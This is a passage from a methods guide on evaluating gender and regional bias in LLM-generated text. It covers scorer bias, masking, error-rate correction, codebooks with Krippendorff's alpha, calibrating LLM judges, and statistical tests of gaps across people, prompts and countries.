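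Ordinary profiles contain many sentences that are neither agentic nor communal, such as "Reske holds a doctorate in economics." The classifier has no neutral label, so it must label these sentences agentic or communal. If it labels most of them agentic, a profile with more plain career facts will seem to describe a more assertive person.

LABE also combines agency and competence in one label. Its instructions to annotators define agentic language as "achievement-oriented" and communal language as "social or service-oriented". A sentence about winning a prize can get the same label as a sentence about giving orders, so LABE cannot show whether women get less credit for ability.

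### When the scorer is biased

When a scorer is given a politician's name, its score may reflect the politician as well as the sentence. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* tested for this. The researchers took 450 news sentences, split equally between positive, neutral and negative, and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each. They left out sentences that would become false or nonsensical with another name, and made male and female versions of the rest. Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards the politician in six languages.

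A reliable scorer would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. The researchers measured departures from this with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of names that receive a given label for one sentence, and the sum runs over the three labels. H is zero if all 1,319 names get the same label. If 90 per cent get "positive" and 10 per cent "neutral", H is 0.47 with base-2 logarithms. The average H over the 450 sentences was above zero for every model in every language.

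The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. This greatly reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases, so most of the bias came from what the models associated with particular politicians. Some bias remained, with women's names averaging +0.03 and men's −0.01 on a scale where neutral and positive are one step apart. That gap of 0.04 is equivalent to moving one label up a step in every 25 sentences. Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower, and "Vladimir" appeared three times among the ten lowest-scoring names.

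The same group found a similar pattern in newer models. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with 984 politicians, as well as countries and companies. They wrote sentences whose content alone determines the right label. In one, X circulated an ambitious policy plan but its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, so a model should label X "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

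| Average score | Higher group | Lower group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | Women: 0.075 | Men: −0.019 |
| Countries | Western industrialised: 0.277 | Global South: −0.053 |

A score of 1 means that a name raises a label by one standard deviation of the scores different names get in the same sentence. The gap between countries is more than three times the gap between women and men, so comparisons by region seem at greater risk. Labelling in Russian or Chinese made the effects smaller but did not reverse them.

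Some of the gender gap may be due to party affiliation. The models scored left-wing politicians higher than right-wing ones, and 90 per cent of the far-right politicians in the group's earlier list were men. The results for invented names, which have no party, suggest that the models also have a small preference for women that party doesn't explain.

Elbouanani and colleagues did not test GPT or Gemini, and they studied single sentences rather than whole profiles. The direction of the bias still matters for an evaluator, because a scorer that favours women could hide a slant against them in the profiles, and one that favours Western countries could report a slant against African ministers where none exists.

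### Masking

The usual remedy is to hide who the person is before scoring. The evaluator replaces names, pronouns and countries with neutral placeholders:

> Person A, a parent of two, became finance minister of Country A in 2021. Protests forced them to withdraw a fuel tax.

Each person in the text needs a different placeholder, or the scorer can't tell whom a sentence praises. The evaluator also has to replace less obvious clues, such as nationalities, capital cities, currencies, parties and words like "mother" or "chairwoman". In languages with grammatical gender, the evaluator has to replace gendered adjectives and job titles too.

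Even careful masking leaves traces. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real but anonymous job-seeker profiles. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for each profile under each of 40 names, which were split equally between women and men and between German and Turkish. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, for instance changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater".

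A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably tell résumés written for women's names from those written for men's. It relied on the models' small preferences among neutral German synonyms. The classifier was much less successful at telling German from Turkish names. Since every name was used with the same 30 profiles, the differences between groups came from the models' wording rather than the applicants' careers.

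A scorer might use such clues to infer a minister's gender. Removing them all could also remove differences in wording that the evaluator wants to measure as slant. Masking cannot hide a famous career such as Angela Merkel's. In a regional comparison, mentioning a civil war or a debt default may reveal the country, but removing it would remove part of the minister's record.

Evaluators can use a name swap to check how much the scorer's bias still affects the results. They put a woman's name and pronouns into a masked profile and score it, then do the same with a man's. The text is otherwise identical, so any consistent difference comes from the scorer. Averaging the two scores for each profile removes much of this bias.

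### How unequal errors create a false gap

A scorer can also make more mistakes about one group because the texts differ. Suppose 40 per cent of sentences about men are truly agentic, and the same is true for women. A classifier finds 90 per cent of these in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the non-agentic sentences about men and 15 per cent of the non-agentic sentences about women.

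| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic sentences it flags | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| Other sentences it flags | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| Reported agentic share | 42% | 45% |

A classifier that is 90 per cent accurate for men and 87 per cent accurate for women can produce a gap of three points where there is none. For the three models in LABE, the share of agentic sentences differed between women and men by only about 3 to 6 points, so an error of this size could account for much of the difference. Wan and Chang report their classifier's accuracy for all sentences together, not separately for women and men.

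The same errors can hide a real slant. If only 36 per cent of the sentences about women were agentic, the classifier would label 42 per cent as agentic (0.36 × 0.90 + 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.42), and the two groups would look identical.

Equal error rates are less harmful because they shrink the gap between groups without reversing it. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent in both groups, a true gap of five points would show up as four.

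An evaluator who knows the error rates can undo their effect:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For women this gives (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.40, which is correct.

### Checking the scorer on hand-labelled text

The error rates have to come from hand-labelled sentences. These should be a random sample from the profiles under test, with equal numbers from each group, and should cover many different people. The labellers should see masked text, work independently, and be native speakers of the language they label.

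Hamborg and Donnay offer a useful model for instructing raters. They had five crowdworkers rate each sentence on a seven-point scale. Asking the workers to take the perspective of the sentence's author helped them set aside their own feelings about a politician. They also mixed in test sentences with an obvious answer and discarded all the ratings of anyone who got one wrong.

They kept a sentence only if at least four of the five raters gave it the same label (positive, neutral or negative), which left about half. That makes sense for training a classifier, but a validation sample should keep the disputed sentences, because the scorer will have to label sentences like them too. The evaluator can use the majority label and report the error rates with and without the disputed sentences.

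The evaluator then calculates the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately for each group. This takes more labels than most studies collect. An evaluator needs about 1,100 sentences per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 10 and 15 per cent, and more if many of the sentences come from the same profiles. A check of 50 sentences can reveal that a scorer fails badly, but is too small to reveal that it is slightly less accurate for women or for African ministers.

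Uncertainty in these error rates makes the corrected gap more uncertain. If the gap's margin of error is too wide, labelling more sentences by hand may narrow it more than generating more profiles would.

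## Coding what a text selects, stresses and leaves out

Scoring each sentence separately misses what a text leaves out and the order in which it presents facts. If a profile never mentions Reske's doctorate, there is no sentence to score, and if it mentions the doctorate last, that sentence gets the same score as it would at the top. To capture selection and order, communication researchers have people read whole texts and answer fixed questions about them.

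### Codebooks and coders

A codebook lists the questions coders answer about each text, the permitted answers, and rules for doubtful cases. Researchers train several coders to use it and have them label the same texts independently. They then measure how well the coders agree and rewrite the rules that caused disagreements.

*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) describes the coding of thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Nineteen students marked passages that used any of 15 broad frames, such as economics, morality or security, and chose a primary frame for each article. At first, most articles had only one coder, and coders heard little about how well they agreed. Later, nearly every article had at least two coders, and weekly meetings covered the frames they most often confused. In the last stage, coders who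 had chosen different primary frames met to discuss them. Agreement on immigration articles was significantly higher in that stage than in the first, even though only one coder had worked on both. This suggests that the better guidelines and training helped, though it wasn't a controlled experiment. The guidelines are public as *The Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020).

Card and colleagues regard many of the coders' remaining disagreements as valid differences in interpretation. For example, one editorial began by discussing critics of illegal immigration who wanted stricter laws. One coder labelled the passage as policy and another as public opinion, and both labels are defensible.

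Coders also differ in how readily they see a frame. The average number of frames per article ranged from 2.0 for one coder to 3.7 for another. In a study of profiles, each coder should therefore get the same mix of women and men. If the coder who sees the most hedged praise read mainly women's profiles, the results would show a gap that isn't in the texts.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Simple percentage agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because coders will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

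α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between coders, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 50 profiles and record whether each opens with a controversy. They both answer "yes" for 5 profiles and "no" for 40, and they disagree on 5. They agree on 90 per cent of the profiles, so D_o is 0.10. Together they gave 100 answers, 15 "yes" and 85 "no". Two answers drawn at random from these would differ with probability 2 × 15 × 85 / (100 × 99) = 0.258, which is D_e. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.258 = 0.61. If half of the 100 answers had been "yes", alpha would have been 0.80 with the same 90 per cent agreement.

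Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. By that standard, the codes in this example are not good enough, despite the 90 per cent agreement. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing answers and ordered scales, where a one-step disagreement counts for less than a three-step one.

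### A small codebook for profiles

Consider another invented profile of Hanna Reske:

> Hanna Reske has faced criticism since 2022, when protests made her withdraw a fuel tax. A mother of two, she became finance minister in 2021 after eleven years at the central bank. Her team reached a pension agreement with the unions in four months, and a strong economy helped to halve the budget deficit. "She has proved a surprisingly able minister," said Karl Voss, her predecessor.

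Six questions cover most of what this profile selects and stresses.

| Question | Possible codes | Code for this profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the first fact? | Career, achievement, setback, family, appearance, other | Setback |
| Does it mention family or appearance? | No, or yes with the sentence number | Family, sentence 2 |
| Who gets credit for each achievement? | Own work, team, luck or circumstances, nobody | Pension agreement: team. Deficit: circumstances |
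| Is there a controversy in the opening? | Yes or no | Yes |
| How much praise comes with a hedge? | Number of cases, and whose words they are | One, in a quotation |
| Who is quoted? | Role and gender of each person | A male predecessor |

Each question needs rules. For example, the rules could define "opening" as the first two sentences and count a policy reversal as a controversy only if the text mentions criticism or protest. When coding credit, coders should record what the sentence states, even if they know it is wrong. Otherwise, coders who follow politics would give different answers from those who don't.

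The deficit is the hardest case here. "A strong economy helped" implies that something else helped too, perhaps Reske, but the sentence doesn't name her. One coder could reasonably choose "circumstances" and another "nobody". If coders often disagree this way, the codebook needs an example of such a sentence with a ruling, and the coders need to relabel the earlier profiles under the new rule. The evaluator should settle these rules on practice texts, because changing a rule after seeing the gap between women and men could create or remove that gap.

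### Measuring what a text leaves out

A dossier makes omission measurable because it lists the facts the model could have included. The evaluator numbers these facts, and coders record whether each one appears in each profile and in what order. The invented profile leaves out Reske's doctorate. It also adds a claim about a strong economy, which isn't in her record, so additions need their own code.

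Suppose a model writes 200 profiles from a woman's dossier and 200 from a man's, and the dossiers are otherwise identical. The results for four of the facts might look like this:

| Fact | Share of women's profiles | Share of men's profiles | Average place, women | Average place, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | 60% | 80% | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Deficit halved | 95% | 95% | 4.0 | 2.2 |
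| Fuel tax withdrawn | 90% | 70% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Two children | 55% | 20% | 2.4 | 5.3 |

Nearly every profile mentions the deficit, so a count of omissions would show no difference, but the deficit comes almost two places later on average in women's profiles than in men's. Average position can mislead, because putting the children first pushes every other fact down by one. Checking pairs of facts also helps, for example how often the deficit comes before the children in profiles that mention both.

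A profile can also include a fact but state it vaguely. "Has a background in economics" gives the field of the doctorate but not the degree, so coders should record whether a profile states each fact precisely, states it vaguely or omits it. Profiles in the two groups also need the same length limit, since a shorter text has room for fewer facts.

Deciding what a text should have included is harder without a dossier. Noels and colleagues used other models' descriptions as the standard. They had an LLM judge check each description of a political figure for praise or accusations relating to international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80 per cent of models mentioned a point, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. For 310 people born in developed countries other than the United States, most models agreed on at least one accusation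 of a crime. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9 per cent of them.

This standard is weaker than a dossier because a fact that most models leave out never counts as missing, and most of the models were Western. There was also less consensus for some regions. The models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of 57 people born in China, compared with 102 of 408 born in other Asian countries. Three of the models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

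### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in real descriptions of older people's needs, which social workers at a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used descriptions of 200 to 500 words and excluded any that a swap would make implausible, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation and then wrote a version of each description with the gender changed. Rickman kept only the 617 pairs in which each sentence had the same word count in both versions, not counting gendered words.

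Four models summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were released in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019. Each model wrote summaries under six length limits, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Rickman tested three sentiment scorers on the original pairs before using them. One gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. The other two were the regard classifier from Sheng and colleagues and SiEBERT, which labels text positive or negative. Rickman then fitted this model to each scorer's results:

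score = β₀ + β₁ × model + β₂ × male + β₃ × (model × male) + β₄ × length limit + u + ε

"Male" is 1 for a man's version and 0 for a woman's. BART is the baseline, so β₂ is the gap between men and women in BART's summaries, and β₃ is how far another model's gap differs from BART's. The term u gives each record its own starting level with each summarising model, because some people's circumstances are grimmer than others'. The term ε is the remaining variation. This is called a mixed-effects model because it combines effects shared by all records with effects specific to each one.

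For Gemma, the SiEBERT estimates are β₂ = −0.009 and β₃ = −0.033, so men's summaries scored 0.042 lower than women's on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the gap for all four models as women's score minus men's.

| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 0.007* | 0.042* |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| BART | −0.004 | 0.009* |
| T5 | −0.005* | −0.010* |

*Unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

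On these scores alone, Gemma appears to treat women slightly better. But the scorers are a poor guide, because their scores barely correlated with each other (0.09). Rickman also counted words on four themes, and those counts help explain the result.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
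| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical health words and 8 per cent more mental health words for men than for women. Its summaries of women were more positive at least partly because they included less about health problems. This could put women at a disadvantage in care assessments, because councils allocate care according to need.

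Rickman also looked for individual words that differed, using two tests. One compared total counts. The other was a regression that compared the two versions of each record:

log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁ × male + length limit + record

For "unable" in Gemma's summaries, β₁ was 0.30. Since e^0.30 is 1.35, the word was 35 per cent more frequent for men (373 uses, compared with 276 for women). Rickman reported a word only if it passed both tests, with a correction for the number of words tested. Thirty-four words passed for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

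Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, against 478 for men), as in statements that a woman managed well despite her limitations. In one pair, the man's text listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

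The word "text" had the widest gap in raw counts, with 5,042 uses for women and 2,726 for men. Gemma more often began women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and more often began men's with the needs themselves. Under a tight length limit, the longer opening could leave less room for medical details. This might explain part of the gap in health words, although Rickman did not test that.

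If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model may have omitted it from the woman's or invented it for the man's. To find out which, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. The models invented a diagnosis 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities, 11 times for women and 7 for men. The differences therefore came almost entirely from omission.

The result for Llama 3 is fairly strong evidence that any gap in sentiment is small. The SiEBERT estimate and its test statistic imply a 95 per cent interval from about −0.014 to 0.003, which excludes a gap as large as Gemma's. But Llama 3 had also rewritten all the records, which may have made them easier for it to summarise evenly. Rickman warns that the methods may miss subtler differences in framing. The theme counts are also less certain than they look, because the test treated every word as separate evidence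 even though there were six summaries of each version of a record.

The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and newer ones may behave differently. The study still shows that two models of similar size and age can differ greatly on the same records. It also shows why an evaluator has to decide what counts as favourable before scoring, since leaving a setback out of a minister's profile helps the minister, but leaving an illness out of a care record can harm the patient.

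### Praise and conflict in the opening

The opening of an encyclopedia article is worth coding separately because many readers read nothing else. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* compared the openings of 374 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. A small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, answered two yes-or-no questions about each sentence: whether it praised someone or something, and whether it focused on a dispute instead of merely mentioning one. An opening's score was the share of its sentences that got a "yes".

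| Correlation between the two encyclopedias | Praise | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American politics | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Geopolitics | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Articles with a lot of praise on Wikipedia tended to have a lot on Grokipedia too. The main exceptions were in American politics, where Grokipedia's openings on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's.

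A correlation compares the rankings or patterns of paired scores but doesn't measure their overall level. If Grokipedia had added the same amount of praise to every article, the correlation would be perfect, so an evaluator also needs the average difference between the paired scores. The labels are another weak point, because the researchers chose the model after inspecting its results by eye and don't report how well its labels agree with those of human coders. Other models' scores correlated moderately to highly with its scores, but models can share the same mistakes.

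### A jury with an expert check

Pastorino and Moosavi did compare their LLM judges with people when they built FIFO, their benchmark of news summaries. They defined a summary as "framed" if it presented the event through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by selective emphasis, loaded wording or assigning blame. Three OpenAI models labelled each of 15,499 summaries, and FIFO uses the majority label. An expert then labelled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases. Agreement between the majority labels and the expert labels was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does.

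The experts judged 77.8 per cent of the summaries the jury had labelled "framed" to be framed, and 16.3 per cent of those it had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each "framed" label as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" label as 0.163. If the jury labelled 60 per cent of a system's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate would be 53 per cent (0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163).

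Even in health and science, where the human writers framed 31 per cent of their summaries, many larger models had higher calibrated rates. Models fine-tuned on human summaries from the same collection had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Texts labelled "framed" were longer on average (147 words against 83), which is another reason to compare groups at equal length.

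The label "framed" doesn't show whom the framing favours. A model could frame half of its texts about women and half of its texts about men while flattering only the men. For profiles, judges also need to record the direction of the framing.

### Four judges and two encyclopedias

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used a scale that records the direction of bias. They collected 1,394 pairs of articles on people who had served in government in 145 countries between 2016 and 2023. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every full article once, on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favour", with "fully neutral" in the middle.

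On average, the judges rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's as biased, more often in the politician's favour. All four judges, including Grok, the model that writes Grokipedia, rated it less neutral than Wikipedia. But the number of articles rated neutral varied widely from judge to judge.

| Share rated neutral | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
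| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25 per cent of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9 per cent. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24 per cent of articles, although their ratings were within one step of each other for 88 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, well below the usual minimum for human coders.

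Judges with different thresholds for bias can agree on which encyclopedia is more slanted but disagree on how many articles are biased. If each judge calls an article biased when its slant passes that judge's own threshold, a strict judge will call most articles biased and a lenient one very few, but both will find more bias in the encyclopedia with more slant.

Cut-offs also affect the size of the gap, because moving a cut-off changes more labels when many articles lie close to it. A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that the strength of slant follows a bell curve with the same spread in both encyclopedias. Their averages are then 0.63 standard deviations apart by Claude's figures, 0.30 by Mistral's, 0.26 by DeepSeek's and 0.12 by Grok's. Different cut-offs can explain the slight difference between Mistral's and DeepSeek's gaps, but not why Claude's is so much wider or Grok's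 so much narrower. Claude may detect slant that the other models miss, or its labels may reflect some other difference between the encyclopedias, such as length or style.

The cut-offs seem to come more from the models than from the instructions. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

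The ranking is therefore more believable than the figure of 39 per cent, which depends on the choice of judges. The figure would have been 85 per cent with Claude as the only judge and 16 per cent with DeepSeek. Even the ranking could be wrong if all four judges share a bias. The prompt also named each politician, which can affect a judge's ratings. Vlahos and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the ratings with those of human coders.

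### Calibrating a judge against human coders

An evaluator can calibrate an LLM judge the same way as a sentence classifier, using each group's detection and false-alarm rates. The human coders should use the same codebook as the judge but not see its labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction formula for LLM judges and shows how to calculate the corrected estimate's margin of error.

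Suppose human coders would find hedged praise in 30 per cent of women's profiles and 20 per cent of men's. A strict judge flags 95 per cent of the profiles that contain hedged praise, but also 60 per cent of those that don't. A lenient judge flags 45 per cent and 2 per cent respectively.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge, reported | 70.5% | 67.0% | 3.5 points |
| Lenient judge, reported | 14.9% | 10.6% | 4.3 points |
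| Either judge, corrected | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

For the strict judge, the corrected share for women is (0.705 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.30. Both judges' uncorrected shares rank the groups correctly but understate the gap by more than half. The corrected shares agree, which is a useful check in real studies. If two judges' corrected shares still differ by more than their margins of error, at least one set of error rates is probably wrong for these texts.

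Weights like those in FIFO would not recover this gap. They depend on how common the feature is in the sample used to calculate them, so applying one set to both groups shrinks the estimated gap. With weights from a sample with equal numbers of women and men, the estimate would be about 1 point for the strict judge and 3 for the lenient one. Calculating separate weights for each group would avoid this. Detection and false-alarm rates can stay the same when the feature becomes more or less common, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer them when the human-labelled sample differs from the texts under test.

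The margin of error has to include uncertainty about the judge. In the formula from Lee and colleagues, the variance of a corrected share θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

Here p is the share of n texts in which the judge reports the feature, d is the judge's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The human coders found the feature in m₁ of the texts they labelled and did not find it in m₀. Dividing by (d − f)² makes the variance grow rapidly as d and f approach each other, so a poor judge makes the estimate imprecise.

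Suppose a better judge has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the true share is 40 per cent. With 1,000 profiles and 100 human-labelled texts of each kind, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Generating 10,000 profiles would reduce it only to about 7 points. Keeping 1,000 profiles but labelling 400 texts of each kind by hand would reduce it to 5.5.

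The formula treats the human labels as correct, which is reasonable for whether a profile mentions children but less so for whether it hedges praise. If the coders' alpha on a question is low, the evaluator should rewrite the question before paying for more labels. Otherwise, the judge's error rates would depend on which coder read which profile.

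## Testing whether a difference is real and large enough to matter

Even if every score is perfectly accurate, a gap might not reappear with other people. Suppose a model writes five profiles of each of 100 women and 100 men in similar jobs. On average, 33 per cent of the sentences about the men credit them with competence, compared with 30 per cent of the sentences about the women, a gap of 0.03. The thousand profiles describe only 200 people, so they provide weaker evidence than profiles of a thousand different people would.

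### Why the person is the unit of evidence

The scores vary for two reasons. Some careers attract more credit than others, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. The model also words each profile differently, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15 between profiles of the same person. More profiles of Jonas Tolk average out the differences in wording, but they all describe the same career. If his record is unusually impressive, a sixth profile will probably score high too.

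An evaluator who treats the 1,000 profiles as independent calculates this standard error for the gap:

√[(0.10² + 0.15²) × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.011

The gap is 2.6 times its standard error, and p is about 0.01. In other words, if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 1 per cent of the time. But the calculation counts each career five times. Averaging each person's five profiles first gives a different answer:

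√[(0.10² + 0.15²/5) × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.017

Now p is about 0.08, so the evidence is much weaker than it seemed.

Generating more profiles of the same people helps only up to a point. The last column below gives the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance (known as 80 per cent power) of detecting a true gap of 0.03 at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

| Profiles per person | Standard error with 100 people per group | People needed per group |
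| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.025 | 567 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 253 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 195 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 175 |

With 100 people per group and five profiles each, the power is only 42 per cent, so the study would more often miss such a gap than find it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. On another reading test, the same adjustment changed the standard error by only 10 per cent, because answers about the same passage were less alike. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) gives a similar example with generated stories, where 1,765 sets of narratives came from 90 character profiles.

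Setting the temperature to zero can push different people's scores further apart, so it doesn't solve the problem. In a simple example from Miller, it triples the variance between questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who has included every female finance minister in the world might treat the people as a fixed set, since there is nobody left to sample. Only the wording is then random, so for these 200 people the standard error is 0.0095 and p is about 0.002. That is good evidence that the model gives these men more credit than these women. But any two groups of real people will differ somewhat, and with enough repeats even a trivial difference passes this test.

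To test whether gender is related to the gap, the evaluator can shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" among the 200 people thousands of times, keeping each person's profiles together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Here it would again be about 0.08. In a comparison of regions, the unit of analysis is usually the country, as with the ten jurisdictions in the Oversight Board's study of refusals.

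### Pairs, prompts and countries

A name swap needs far fewer dossiers because both versions describe the same career. For each dossier, the evaluator subtracts the woman's average score from the man's. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of dossiers. With 100 dossiers and five profiles of each version, the standard error could be as low as 0.0095, and a gap of 0.03 would then have a p-value of about 0.002. The standard error is higher if the gap varies from dossier to dossier. An unpaired test, such as the one in the Kelly and Joseph study, lacks the advantage of comparing two versions of the same career.

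Pairing improves precision less when the pairs are matched real people, because their careers are only similar. If the underlying scores within pairs were correlated at 0.5, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.017 to 0.014, and p would fall from 0.08 to 0.03.

Real studies also use several prompts and countries. A mixed-effects model can allow for all of them:

score = b₀ + b₁ × woman + person + prompt + country + error

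b₁ is the gap, as in the regression for ministers. The terms for person, prompt and country are random effects, like the term for each care record in Rickman's study, and the model estimates how widely they vary. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for language models that fill in blanks, with random effects for the sentence template and the trait word.

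This basic version assumes that the gap is the same for every prompt and country. If everyone gets the same prompts, one that draws out praise raises both groups' scores and leaves the gap unchanged. A prompt that draws out more praise for men does change it, so the formula needs two more terms:

score = b₀ + (b₁ + g_prompt + g_country) × woman + person + prompt + country + error

Here g_prompt and g_country are how far the gap for a particular prompt or country is from the average gap. If the gap had a standard deviation of 0.02 between prompts, its standard error in the original example would rise from 0.017 to 0.026 with a single prompt. With five prompts, one for each profile of a person, it would be 0.019. A study with only one prompt can't detect this extra uncertainty. With three or four prompts or countries, the estimate of how much the gap varies is very rough, so it is better to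 report each gap separately.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied a model of this kind to safety ratings and political labels. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than they should have been. In the safety ratings, the choice of LLM judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, the largest share, and the prompt's wording for less than half a per cent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error but took nine times as many model calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many calls as the original and reduced the error by only another 5 per cent.

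In Amayuelas and colleagues' study of political topics, prompt wording accounted for most of the variation, so the main source of noise depends on the task. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find it.

Names can be a source of variation too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a name-swap study in Japan, included random effects for the résumé, the model and the name pair. It also adjusted for name length, because Japanese men's names tend to be longer than women's.

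### Testing many traits at once

An evaluator who tests 40 unrelated features at the 5 per cent level has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the model has no slant. Two standard corrections for this are Holm's method, which limits the chance of reporting any false gap, and the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false gaps among those reported.

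Suppose an evaluator tests ten features and six have p-values below 0.05:

| Feature | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family mentions | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Communal words | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Hedged praise | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Standout words | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Quoted critics | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Length | 0.040 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

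Holm's method uses limits of 0.05 divided by 10, then by 9, and so on, and stops at the first feature that fails, so it accepts two features. The Benjamini-Hochberg method uses limits of 0.05 × rank / 10 and accepts every feature down to the last one that passes, which gives four. The software package *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison between models, so its users can't correct only for the comparisons they decide to report.

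The best protection is to choose one or two main measures before generating the texts, such as the share of sentences that credit competence and the share of profiles with hedged praise. The plan should also fix the prompts, the scorer and the rules for excluding texts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that model output is so easy to generate that researchers can quickly try many prompts, settings and ways of processing the answers. Messing cites a re-analysis which found that deliberately choosing the labelling model and prompt could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of significant effects.

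Searching other features is still useful if the report labels the search as exploratory. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg method when an exploratory search covers a limited set of tests. For an open-ended search, it recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, without claiming significance.

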